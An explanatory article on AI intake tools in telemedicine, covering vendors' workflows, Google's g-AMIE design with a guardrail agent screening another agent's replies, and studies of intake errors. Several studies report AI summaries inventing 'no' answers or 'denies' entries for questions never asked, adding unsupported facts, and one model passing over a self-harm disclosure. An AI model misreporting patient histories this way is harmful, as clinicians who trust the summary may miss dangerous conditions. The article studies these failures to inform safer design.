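# AI symptom intake in telemedicine: clinician responsibility, patient disclosure and the evidence on review

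## What does an AI intake tool do in a telemedicine visit?

In telemedicine, a patient consults a doctor or nurse practitioner by video, phone or written message. The clinician first needs a history, the patient's account of their symptoms, past illness, medicines, allergies and circumstances. At an in-person visit, the clinician gets this by asking the patient. Some telemedicine services now use an AI intake tool, software that asks many of these questions before the clinician takes over. The clinician still makes the diagnosis and decides whether to prescribe.

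Large hospital systems use these tools. KFF Health News reported in *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* that K Health, which builds one, supplies six health networks, including Mass General Brigham (the biggest hospital chain in Massachusetts), the Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Services that advertise an AI interview can differ considerably in what information the clinician receives and in whether the clinician ever speaks to the patient.

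### From request to prescription

Maple, a Canadian telemedicine company, publishes instructions for patients and clinicians that show both sides of a visit. According to *Patient experience* (2025), the patient opens the app, presses "Get care", ticks symptoms on a list and describes how she feels. In some of Maple's programmes, the AI then asks follow-up questions about the symptoms, the medical history and the reason for the visit. The person typing may be the account holder rather than the patient, so the history can be second-hand.

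The exchange produces a transcript and an AI summary. The transcript is the full record of the AI's questions and the patient's answers. The summary is a shorter text that the software writes from the transcript for the clinician. Maple's *AI intake assistant*, a guide for clinicians, explains where to find each. A clinician reviewing requests on the triage screen clicks "View Intake" to read the summary and can click "Transcript" to open the whole conversation.

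If the clinician accepts the request, the questions and answers become part of the medical record. The summary also appears in the clinician's private notepad, where the clinician can edit it. Maple holds clinicians responsible for checking the AI's summary with the patient during the consultation, correcting whatever does not fit, and making their own assessment. It also recommends a separate note recording that they reviewed the transcript. The guide's example note confirms the history "as per AI intake" and adds that the patient "also stated no fever", which apparently came up in the consultation. The guide gives no figures on how often clinicians do all this.

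The consultation takes place by text, phone or video and ends with the clinician's decision, which may be advice, a prescription or both. The prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy, or the medicine is delivered to her home, and she can read the visit notes in the app, according to Maple's app-store listing. She also gets the transcript, which Maple saves as a PDF with the consultation summary, according to its *AI intake assistant* page for patients.

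### A hypothetical case

In this hypothetical case, a woman opens a telemedicine app and asks for an antibiotic because it burns when she urinates. While answering the AI's questions, she mentions in passing that she has had a fever and that her back hurts. The transcript contains all of these details, but the AI summary leaves out only the fever.

Burning urination without other symptoms often means a bladder infection, which doctors can usually treat remotely. Fever together with back pain is a red flag, a symptom or fact that may signal a dangerous condition and needs prompt attention. It may mean the infection has spread to a kidney, a condition called pyelonephritis. Some common antibiotics for bladder infections don't reach high enough levels in the kidney to cure an infection there, and a kidney infection can spread to the blood. A clinician who reads only the summary might attribute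 the back pain to a strained muscle and prescribe an antibiotic suited to a bladder infection when the patient has a kidney infection.

Urinary tract infection is a routine complaint for these services. Mass General Brigham's *24/7 Virtual Primary Care* lists it among the acute conditions treated by the organisation's telemedicine programme, Care Connect. Steven Lin, chief of primary care at Stanford's medical school, told KFF Health News that the Care Connect tool is at present safest for urgent-care problems, such as urinary infections. He was more doubtful about its use for patients with several chronic illnesses. The invented patient is therefore close to the kind of case for which even a cautious observer thinks the tool is suitable.

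### Live and asynchronous visits

In a live visit the clinician and the patient are in contact at the same time. Care Connect works this way. Mass General Brigham states in the programme's terms of service that the patient must take part in a live video conversation with the provider. Tammy MacDonald, a patient whom KFF Health News interviewed, chatted with the AI for about ten minutes, the software sent a summary to a doctor, and she had a video appointment a day or two later. (The sequence is not invariable. When she later wanted vaccinations for a trip, she dealt only with the chatbot before going to a travel clinic.)

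In a live visit, the doctor can ask the woman with burning urination about fever even if the summary doesn't mention it, and on video may notice that she looks ill. In a live visit by text, the clinician can still ask questions but sees only what she types.

In an asynchronous review, a clinician checks the case later, without live contact with the patient. *Virtual Care Questions* describes how this works at Fabric Health, a company whose software runs such visits for health systems. The patient completes an interview of about five minutes, and the number of questions depends on the condition. A clinician from the patient's state then reviews the symptoms and writes a treatment plan. The patient can request a phone call, but the clinician decides whether to make it and may not call if the interview answers are sufficient for a diagnosis. Patients can send messages afterwards, and in most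 of the health systems they can contest a diagnosis during the follow-up period.

An AI summary matters much more in a visit of this kind, because everything the clinician knows about the woman's illness that day comes from the intake unless the clinician decides to call or write to her. If the summary omits the fever and the clinician does not open the transcript, the fever may not come up again until the woman writes back to report that the antibiotic is not working.

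### How the software picks the next question

The oldest kind of intake is a fixed questionnaire, which asks every patient the same questions in the same order. A branching questionnaire adds rules, so that a patient who ticks "burning urination" gets questions about fever, back pain and pregnancy, while a patient with a rash does not. In both kinds, people write the questions in advance and can check every path through them. Each answer is stored in its own field, so the software can print a "yes" to "fever" for the clinician without interpreting anything.

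A large language model, by contrast, is a program trained on a large quantity of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. It composes each question from the conversation so far and the service's standing instructions, so the patient can write as she would talk. If she types that her back has ached since the shivering began, the model can produce a question about whether she has taken her temperature, even though nobody wrote a rule for that sentence. But a question about fever appears only if the model produces it, and two patients with the same complaint may get different interviews. The answers are also unstructured text, which must be condensed before a busy clinician can use it. A designer can make omissions less likely by instructing the model to cover a list of required questions, though this is a weaker guarantee than a form that can't be submitted with a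 blank field.

Some tools fit neither description neatly. At Cedars-Sinai, patients answer about 25 questions in five minutes in what the hospital calls a structured dynamic interview. Cedars-Sinai's *Tool Mechanism & Limitations* attributes the results to supervised machine-learning models, which learn from past cases with recorded diagnoses. K Health first trained them on the records of two million patients of an Israeli health organisation and later retrained them on interviews from its own platform. The models cover 220 common conditions. Yet Jason Moore, who chairs the hospital's department of computational biomedicine, described the app as "a chatbot, like ChatGPT" in Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai creates patient-facing AI app*. Both accounts may be right, since a company can put a conversational interface on a statistical model. A chat window is therefore poor evidence of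 how the software chooses its questions. Maple describes a conversation with follow-up questions and does not name the type of model.

### What the tool passes on

**Some tools only take a history**, including Maple's. Maple describes it to patients as an administrative feature that gathers and summarises information for the clinician, and reserves assessment and treatment for licensed providers. A tool like this must not give individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation fitted to one patient. In the invented case, the clinician would receive an account of burning and back pain, with no opinion about the cause.

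An intake tool that gives no diagnosis can still influence the clinician's, because its designers or its software choose which questions to ask and which answers to include in the summary. For a patient with urinary symptoms, for example, a summary that omits a fever makes a bladder infection seem more likely. The clinician has no machine diagnosis to assess, so the failure to watch for is missing information.

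**History plus suggested diagnoses for the clinician.** Mass General Brigham launched Care Connect in September 2025. After the patient describes the problem, the AI sends the doctor a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan, KFF Health News reported. Twelve physicians around the United States worked with the software, and by mid-December each was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day. Helen Ireland, the physician who manages the programme, said that doctors still make all decisions about care. In its terms of service, Mass General Brigham also assigns diagnosis and treatment solely to the provider, calls the chat an "artificial intelligence-enabled intake tool", and warns that AI output may contain omissions. The clause on AI mentions synthesising medical information and drafting notes for clinicians, which is vaguer than the news report's description.

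Other tools of this design may offer a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. If the software builds the list from the summary that omits the woman's fever, it will probably rank bladder infection first. That faulty suggestion would agree with the summary and could make the error harder to see. If the software uses her full answers, the list may include kidney infection even though the summary gives no reason for it. An attentive clinician would look for the reason and could catch the error.

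At Cedars-Sinai, the app shows the patient possible explanations at the end of the interview and then lets her start a video visit. The physician can also view the software's diagnosis and treatment suggestions, although in the summer of 2024 this required scrolling down, according to Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025). The hospital tells patients that the list is not a diagnosis. The list shows what doctors found in other people with similar symptoms and leaves out conditions that the software rates at roughly 5% probability or less. Cedars-Sinai lists bladder infection and pyelonephritis as separate conditions, so the software can in principle distinguish between the invented patient's two possible diagnoses, provided its calculation includes the fever.

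The Mayo Clinic's version, as the clinic described it in October 2025, is similar. Mayo Clinic's *How does the medical chat work?* says the chat provides information on how doctors diagnosed and treated people with comparable symptoms, but cannot give a definitive diagnosis. Doctronic, an American company, goes further. In November 2026, Doctronic's *Resource Center* called the product an "AI doctor" and offered patients possible diagnoses with probabilities, as well as likely treatment plans. The chat is free, and patients must use it before they can see a physician. A patient who wants a prescription pays $39, or an insurance copayment, for a visit with a licensed physician, who automatically receives the AI summary and sends any prescription to the patient's pharmacy.

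Showing the list to the patient can change what she tells the clinician. A woman who has just read that she probably has a bladder infection may see no reason to mention the fever again. Or she may see "kidney infection" on the list and ask about it, and the clinician then learns about the fever. She may also close the app and never see a clinician, which is one reason Doctronic advises patients to review the AI's recommendations with a medical professional.

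Utah's pilots let AI make part of the prescribing decision. Doctronic's software may renew some existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health's may issue initial prescriptions for acne, under physician review that loosens in stages (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). State and federal laws do not ordinarily let an AI program handle prescriptions, and Utah officials had to waive requirements before the renewals could begin (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

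## How is the AI kept to asking questions while a clinician decides?

Outside pilots like Utah's, an AI intake tool must not give a diagnosis, even when a patient asks for one. That rule takes one sentence to write into a language model's instructions, but it is harder to get the model to follow it through a long conversation, because developers train these models to be helpful and a patient who asks whether her stomach pain could be cancer wants an answer.

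Google's *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of one solution. It describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for medical conversations. Earlier versions of AMIE told patients what might be wrong with them. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat without telling her what it suspects, then sends the case to a primary care physician with suggested diagnoses and a treatment plan. The physician reviews all this later, so the visit is asynchronous, like Fabric Health's.

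g-AMIE may not give individualised medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define to include diagnoses and any medicine, test, referral or change of habits recommended to suit the patient. So it may not tell the woman with burning urination that she probably has a bladder infection or that she should get a urine test. Read literally, the definition also covers "go to an emergency department tonight".

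### The interview and its hidden differential

Three AI agents divide the work. Each is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model with its own instructions and task. A dialogue agent talks to the patient, a guardrail agent checks the dialogue agent's messages before they are sent, and a third agent writes up the case.

The dialogue agent begins by taking a broad history, covering the main complaint, how the illness developed, other symptoms, past illness, and family and social circumstances. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what the patient has said and uses it to choose the next question. When it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, or reaches a turn limit, it moves to a validation phase. It then also updates a list of candidate conditions at every turn and picks questions that would help distinguish between them. This phase ends when the agent's confidence in its refined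 diagnosis is high, or at another turn limit. In the final phase, the agent gives the patient its summary to confirm or correct, takes any last questions, and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.

The patient never sees the list of candidate diagnoses, but it determines much of what she is asked. If the list for the woman with burning urination includes both bladder infection and kidney infection, the agent has a reason to ask about fever, which helps distinguish the two. If kidney infection isn't on the list, the agent may use its remaining questions on other matters, and a fever will then come up only if she mentions it.

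Physicians work in much the same way. Medical schools often teach students to tie their questions to possible diagnoses, and an interview without any hypothesis would be long and unfocused. However, a wrong early guess is known to affect the evidence collected afterwards, so "only collecting information" is not neutral. An intake tool could choose its questions using a hidden differential and then give the clinician only the history. If that history didn't mention fever, the clinician couldn't tell whether the patient had said she had none or the software had never asked.

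With g-AMIE, the physician can check this because the review screen includes the full transcript and the final differential. It doesn't include the earlier lists that steered the interview.

One published test case shows how much can depend on a single question. An actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain, nausea and vomiting. g-AMIE asked about her meals, medicines, weight and family history, then summarised the conversation and invited her to add anything it had missed. She then reported for the first time that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. "You haven't asked about this", she pointed out. In another interview about the same invented patient, the human clinician asked directly about blood in the stool or vomit. The answer included the coffee-ground specks and also black, tarry stools, another possible sign of bleeding.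 The summary g-AMIE gave its patient does not mention the stools.

The example doesn't show which conditions g-AMIE was considering at the time, so a narrow list is only one possible explanation for the gap. Without the invitation at the end, the physician would have reviewed a case of stomach pain with no mention of bleeding.

### Screening every reply

The dialogue agent is instructed not to give advice, but Vedadi and colleagues considered instructions alone too weak a safeguard. The guardrail agent therefore checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individualised medical advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. Rewrites are capped because the patient is waiting for an answer, so the guardrail agent can't guarantee that the final reply is free of such advice.

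To build the screen, the researchers had three medical students independently label 100 conversations (1,309 turns) from an earlier AMIE study on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" advice. The three agreed 80% of the time. The researchers used the average ratings of the two students who agreed most (over 90%) as the standard, put 11 labelled examples into the guardrail agent's instructions and tested the agent on the rest. It matched the standard in 95.96% of cases.

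That is roughly one mistake in 25. Some of those mistakes would be false alarms, which would lead only to a needless rewrite. The true error rate is probably a little higher, because the team used the same conversations to tune the instructions and settled the hardest disagreements by leaving out one student's ratings. The screen checks a dialogue agent that has already been told to withhold advice, so we can't tell from the screen's error rate alone how often advice reaches a patient.

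In the test conversations, the combination worked when patients asked direct questions. When the woman with stomach pain asked if it could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged her worry, declined to discuss specific possibilities and told her that a doctor would review the case. Other replies were harder to classify. g-AMIE told one patient that it "would be helpful" to have a more detailed blood pressure log. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether that is a question about history or a recommendation to monitor blood pressure at home.

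The rule can also delay urgent safety advice. After the patient disclosed the coffee-ground vomit, g-AMIE told her it could be a sign of something significant and she would get instructions by email once a doctor had looked at the case. It did not tell her when to go to hospital, and the reviewing physician added that warning to the message afterwards. The delay is harmless in a simulation, but a real patient with a bleeding ulcer could be at home waiting for the email. A service that adopted this design would need either an exception for emergencies or a way to bring in a clinician at once.

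Some services involve the clinician during the conversation. With Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every AI reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over, according to Vedadi and colleagues. That shortens the delay but takes up a doctor's time during each chat, which g-AMIE is designed to avoid.

### The note and the review screen

After the interview, the third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard format in medical records. The letters stand for four sections:

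- Subjective: what the patient reports, including symptoms, medicines and allergies.
- Objective: measurements and findings, such as temperature or test results.
- Assessment: the differential diagnosis, with reasons.
- Plan: tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up.

The agent first writes the Subjective and Objective sections of the note, which correspond to the AI summary in other tools. Each section has fixed fields, and the agent must enter "N/A" in any field for which the transcript has no information. It then writes the Assessment and Plan using both the transcript and these sections, so a fact missing from the sections can still affect the differential. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient in plain language, explaining the likely diagnosis and the next steps.

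The physician reads all this on a screen that Google calls the clinician cockpit. Ten outpatient physicians helped design it in one-hour sessions. The researchers asked them to think of the AI as a junior doctor checking in by text before finishing a visit. All of them wanted SOAP notes, easy access to the transcript and the ability to edit. The screen has the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft patient message on the right. The physician can change the message and any part of the note, but not the transcript.

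To finish, the physician either approves the message, edited or not, and it goes to the patient, or sends a standard message asking for a follow-up consultation because there isn't enough information. The patient gets no diagnosis or treatment advice until the physician chooses.

### The simulation

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design in a randomised study with 60 invented cases, using a virtual version of the examination in which examiners score medical students on their interviews with actors. Half of the conditions were ones that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. The team favoured difficult cases so that the reviewing physician would have work to do.

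Actors went through each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner (NP) or physician assistant (PA). NPs and PAs see patients themselves, often under some physician supervision. The 20 physicians, ten NPs and ten PAs all had to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note and patient message as g-AMIE. The actors knew they wouldn't get a diagnosis during the chat, but their scripts told them to ask for one.

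Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases on the cockpit screen, and 19 others scored the results. According to *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), the actors, reviewing physicians and scorers did not know whether g-AMIE or a human had taken the history. They may sometimes have guessed, because g-AMIE wrote much longer replies and notes than the humans did.

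| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | NPs and PAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews judged free of individualised advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Interviews that definitely contained advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Red-flag questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct condition ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |

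Each group had 60 interviews, and g-AMIE and the NPs and PAs differed by only one interview on withholding advice. One evaluator rated each conversation, and the students' disagreements show how much that judgement can vary. g-AMIE seems to have kept to the rule about as well as the NPs and PAs did, and its lapses were debatable. Some of the clinicians' lapses were clear, such as when a physician told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine "i will order blood work" before anyone had reviewed the plan.

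Each case came with a list of ten red-flag questions. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, more than either human group. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't ask all ten, since the lists were meant to be broad and had no pass mark. That makes the figure hard to read as a safety score. However, an unasked red-flag question matters more in this design than in a live visit, because the reviewing physician doesn't speak to the patient.

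The figures for ranking the correct condition first come from an automated marker, which also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human evaluators likewise preferred g-AMIE's differentials. The automated marker's scores for treatment plans were much lower throughout: g-AMIE's plans contained 38.5% of the steps in the answer key, compared with 32.9% for the physicians' plans and 34.1% for those of the NPs and PAs.

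Physicians took about 40% less time to review a g-AMIE case than to conduct a full text consultation. The comparison is rough because the consultation times come from an earlier AMIE study with different physicians. It also leaves out any follow-up consultation that the reviewer requests. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human groups' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

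### What the physicians' review added

The arrangement depends on the physician making the decisions, and the results on this point are less encouraging. The reviewers had a median of 12 years in practice and were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. They edited heavily, and across all three groups they saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections, most often the plan.

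The physicians' edits improved only four of g-AMIE's 60 diagnoses (6.7%), worsened 13 (21.7%) and left 43 at the same level of quality. Edits also tended to lower the quality of the tests g-AMIE had recommended, though they improved its follow-up arrangements. The human groups' diagnoses generally got better with editing, but they improved in only 20% of scenarios for the physician group and 16.7% for the NPs and PAs.

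There was less room for improvement with g-AMIE because its full differential already contained the right condition in 91.7% of cases, according to the automated marker. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression towards the mean, in which the group with the highest first scores tends to score lower the second time by chance alone. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the review improved the diagnoses.

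The evaluators also judged the reviewer's decision about what to send the patient. They found it appropriate in 50.0% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 40.0% and 28.3% in the two human groups. This sounds worse than it is, because the scoring form counted imperfect editing as a wrong decision. In 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases the evaluators objected to how the physician had edited the message, or to the fact that the physician had edited it at all. In the remaining 6.7%, or four cases, g-AMIE hadn't gathered enough information. (An appendix to the study mentions only one such case. The larger number is the one that makes the percentages add up to 100.)

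The rating for overall quality, from interview to final decision, is a better measure of the danger. Evaluators rated the process poor or very poor in 20% of g-AMIE's cases (about 12 of 60), compared with 35% and 25% for the human groups. On the scoring form, "poor" means that there was a clinically significant error and that the physician either failed to correct it or made the wrong decision.

These ratings are not fully consistent. The evaluators gave 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases a favourable score for overall quality, which on the form requires a correct decision by the physician, yet they called the decision appropriate in only half. They must have been more lenient on one question than on the other, which I would expect from a long form with one rater per case. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the pattern.

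Some of the trouble came from the working conditions. The reviewers had no training for the task and no particular clinic in mind, so they couldn't know which tests were available. The seven interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing office at once. They found g-AMIE's account of the symptoms too long and dense. They also wanted options beyond the two they had for finishing a case, such as calling the patient, booking a test or sending an ambulance. Evaluators did find several cases, across all three groups, that needed more urgent or direct care than the plan provided.

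The scores may also miss some of what the reviewers contributed. The researchers interpreted the edits as showing that physicians consistently corrected statements in the notes that the transcript didn't support. The hospital warning for the woman with stomach pain was also an improvement, but a diagnosis score would not reflect it.

### How far the results carry over to real patients

Actors work from a script with a known answer. They don't forget their medicines or give up halfway through, and they aren't frightened of an illness. This probably makes history-taking easier for both humans and AI, so coverage of red flags could be lower than 64.2% with real patients. It could also be higher in a service that handles mostly simple complaints, since the researchers deliberately chose harder cases.

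Text chat favours the AI more clearly. g-AMIE can produce a long, sympathetic reply in moments, while a clinician has to type one. The actors rated g-AMIE higher for empathy and listening, and Vedadi and colleagues think its wordiness helped. Clinicians also cannot see whether a patient is pale or short of breath. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* that text-based tests can overestimate an AI's ability because the script puts such signs into words.

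Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) support this point with their own experiment, reported in *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*. They tested AI co-clinician, a newer Google system, in simulated video visits against three primary care physicians who were free to consult normally. This time the physicians did better overall, particularly at identifying red flags and guiding physical examinations. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different cases and software. But g-AMIE's lead on red flags may well depend on the chat window and on the rule that the clinicians it was compared with had to follow.

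Primary care physicians normally discuss a diagnosis as they go, so the rule against it was unfamiliar and may have disrupted their questioning as well as their manner with patients. The NPs and PAs had more years of experience on average and may have had more practice at open-ended history-taking. Stutz and Harris warn against reading the study as proof that g-AMIE is better than clinicians, and they think it probably underestimates what clinicians can do. That warning applies more to the comparisons with clinicians than to the finding that experienced physicians rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses when reviewing its work, although that task was also new to them.

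### What happened to the design

Google has reused parts of g-AMIE in later projects, but not always its strict rule against giving advice. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE told real patients at a Boston clinic about possible diagnoses while a physician watched each chat live.

AI co-clinician still uses one agent to check another. A "Talker" speaks with the patient, and a "Planner" monitors the conversation to keep the Talker within safe clinical limits. According to Shah and colleagues, the Planner also tracks the possible diagnoses and directs the Talker towards missing history. The system therefore still has a hidden differential, but the agent that supervises the conversation now maintains it. Google presents the project as research and does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment at this stage.

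A larger test in ordinary telemedicine is under way. In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen) announced a trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, that would compare AI-supported visits with standard practice. Google had launched the trial by June. The announcement cites the g-AMIE research as background but does not specify whether the AI in the trial will withhold diagnoses from patients, as g-AMIE does, or whether physicians will use g-AMIE's review screen. In August 2026, Google still described AMIE as a research system that needed more study before clinical use.

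## What can go wrong between the patient's answers and the clinician's screen?

In the hypothetical case, the woman reported a fever and the AI summary left it out. This information could also have been lost earlier or reached the clinician too late. The table describes six different failures for the same patient. A clinician who opens the transcript can find a fever that the summary left out, but not one that the patient never mentioned.

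| Failure | Example | Would the transcript reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient does not say it | She thinks the fever is a cold and leaves it out | No |
| The AI does not ask | The interview ends without a question about fever | Only if the clinician notices the gap |
| The AI misunderstands | She writes "burning up last night" and the AI takes it as more pain on urinating | Yes |
| The summary leaves it out | She reports a fever and the summary has only burning and back pain | Yes |
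| The summary changes its meaning | "I haven't taken my temperature" becomes "no fever" | Yes |
| An urgent answer waits | She reports shivering and vomiting early on, and a clinician reads it hours later | Yes, but late |

### What the patient doesn't say

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK fictional medical scenarios. Some consulted one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

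People's incomplete descriptions were part of the problem. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the relevant facts. In seven of those 16, the person added more later. The sample is small, the models are old (GPT-4o was one), and the participants weren't ill. The models were also meant to give advice, whereas an intake tool has instructions to ask for missing information.

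How a tool asks can matter too. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) reviews research on how clinicians find out a patient's main symptom or concern. In one study, family physicians who asked about "something else" left fewer concerns unaddressed than in their earlier visits, without making the visits longer. Intake software could easily ask the same question.

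### What the AI doesn't ask

In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six people acted out 66 primary care cases with a chatbot. Physicians then checked each transcript against a list of facts the interview should have covered. With minimal instructions and no intermediate reasoning, the chatbot covered 54% of the list. Detailed instructions and a reasoning step raised this to 72%. A commercial branching questionnaire covered 51%.

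Some parts of the interviews were much less complete than the averages suggest. The chatbot covered 7% of the family history items when it had detailed instructions but no reasoning step, and 98% when it had both. Patients whose main complaint was fever got some of the least complete interviews. The chatbot ran on a small model. The researchers also ended interviews after 15 turns without telling the chatbot about the limit, so it may have run out of turns before reaching the later topics.

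Newer models also leave gaps, at least in psychiatry. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients built from 1,193 real psychiatric records. GPT-5.5 scored 69% for its interviews and 45% for its notes, against 82% and 89% for experienced clinicians. The two scores must measure partly different things, because another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored higher for its notes than for its interviews. GPT-5.5's lower score for notes therefore shouldn't be read as information lost in writing up.

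A smaller psychiatric study had the opposite result. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with six clinicians at Johns Hopkins. The model drew out 22 of 25 relevant facts, and the clinicians drew out 7 of 18. The facts were basic, such as whether the patient had a job or drank alcohol. The clinicians had only 20 minutes, while intakes at Johns Hopkins routinely take more than an hour.

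The model was much worse at following up. It picked up a safety concern in nine of ten interviews, but in six it changed the subject without acknowledging what the patient had disclosed. When asked about self-harm, one simulated patient said "I just get tired of everything sometimes", and the model went on to ask about concentration. A clinician who got a similar answer spent six turns on it, a difference that would not show up on a checklist of questions asked.

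The most reassuring figures come from a study of real patients by Brodeur and colleagues. Physicians who rated AMIE's conversations at the Boston clinic found few inadequate histories among 98: two for past illness, four for family history and one for medicines. But the study included only patients with a single complaint whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. The raters also worked from the conversations, so they couldn't know what a patient had withheld.

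### When the AI misunderstands

A patient who writes "dizzy" may mean that the room is spinning, that she is unsteady or that she feels faint. These can have different causes, and an AI that assumes one meaning without asking may spend the rest of the interview on the wrong problem. Bean and colleagues saw models base replies on a stray detail, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia".

Dates are another weak point. AMIE told one of the Boston patients that her past operation was still to come, and the supervising physician corrected the error. That was the only factual correction the supervisors reported in 100 chats, but most services don't have a physician watching the chat.

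### What the summary leaves out

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 condense 100 emergency department notes from about 800 words each to about 235. Reviewers found relevant information missing from 47% of the summaries, invented information in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%.

I wouldn't use the 47% as an estimate for AI intake. GPT-4 is an old model, and it was summarising clinicians' notes, not interviews. The most common gaps were physical examination findings, which an intake tool doesn't collect. Only 10% of the summaries left something out of the history of the current problem, the part most like an AI summary of an interview. Some of the gaps were still serious. For example, one summary did not mention a possible Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose. The 42% is also inflated, because GPT-4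 often filled in words that had been blacked out for privacy.

More recent work finds the same kinds of error but doesn't settle which is more common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' charts and reported missing or confusing information more often than made-up information. They may have undercounted the missing facts, because omissions are hard to notice. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* used transcribed conversations, which are closer to intake than charts are, and found that AI summaries added unsupported information more often than human summaries.

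*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in two Chinese hospitals. It compared the histories that a chatbot called PreA took from real patients with the notes that specialists wrote afterwards. The histories agreed in 65.8% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. The two therefore agreed in more than nine in ten of the cases that could be compared. However, the specialists had read PreA's report before seeing the patient, so their notes weren't an independent check.

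### When the summary changes the meaning

Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and whose summary reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety". This presents the patient's guess as a finding, and a clinician who trusts it may not look for a heart or thyroid problem. A summary can also give an exact date for when symptoms began, even though the patient wasn't sure. One of the chart summaries described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate".

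A false "no" is harder to spot. In a medical note, "denies fever" means that someone asked about fever and the patient said no. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Neurological history both twinned and queried by generative artificial intelligence*, show how an AI summary can use "denies" when the information is missing. They had one copy of GPT-4 play patients from published case reports, a second interview them and a third write the summary. The simulated patient had to answer "Negative" whenever the case report didn't contain the information. The summary for a man with headaches said that he "denies" nausea, vomiting and sensitivity to light, although the case report mentioned none of them.

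The researchers' instruction caused that error, but software can fill such gaps without one. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o complete a form from each of its interviews, and across ten interviews it answered "no" to 21 questions on topics that had never come up. Nearly all of these invented answers were correct, because "no" is the usual answer to such questions, and that also makes them hard to notice. A false "no" could harm the rare patient whose answer is "yes". Sorin and Klang's rule is that a summary should record a denial only if the patient made one, and should list unanswered questions as unanswered. g-AMIE's "N/A" fields serve the same purpose.

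### When an urgent answer waits

Even a perfect summary can arrive too late. Sorin and Klang imagine a patient who starts by describing a rash and then mentions that she has been breathless since the morning. They want the software to alert a triage clinician at once, before asking more about the rash, and to let the patient get help without finishing the interview or approving a summary. The g-AMIE patient with coffee-ground vomit had no such way to get help early.

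None of these studies measured how long urgent answers wait. The Boston study couldn't have shown a delay, because a physician was watching every chat. Staff may also start to ignore alerts if too many are false, and Sorin and Klang want researchers to count the unnecessary ones as well.

### Human intake loses information too

Clinicians also miss things. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which patients and physicians described the main complaint differently in 32.6% of cases, with patients typically naming two symptoms and physicians one. This figure measures disagreement rather than error, because a physician may have good reason to put the more dangerous symptom first. Still, the study shows that a patient's second concern can easily drop out of the record even when no software is involved.

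Doctors can also leave out of their notes what patients tell them. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history* (Besnier, Bonnet and Coudert, 2026), 204 French general practitioners took histories as usual while an AI tool transcribed the consultations. Across 942 patients, the doctors wrote down 97 family histories of cancer and the AI recorded 317. The doctors considered much of the AI's extra material irrelevant, but they kept about half of what it had found. The tool did not question patients, so the study does not show whether an AI would ask better questions.

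A fair test would compare an AI tool with the intake it replaces, but few studies do. In *Safety-First Framework for AI-Enabled Anamnesis in Head and Neck Surgery*, Vaira, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies of AI history-taking and found their designs too varied to grade the evidence formally.

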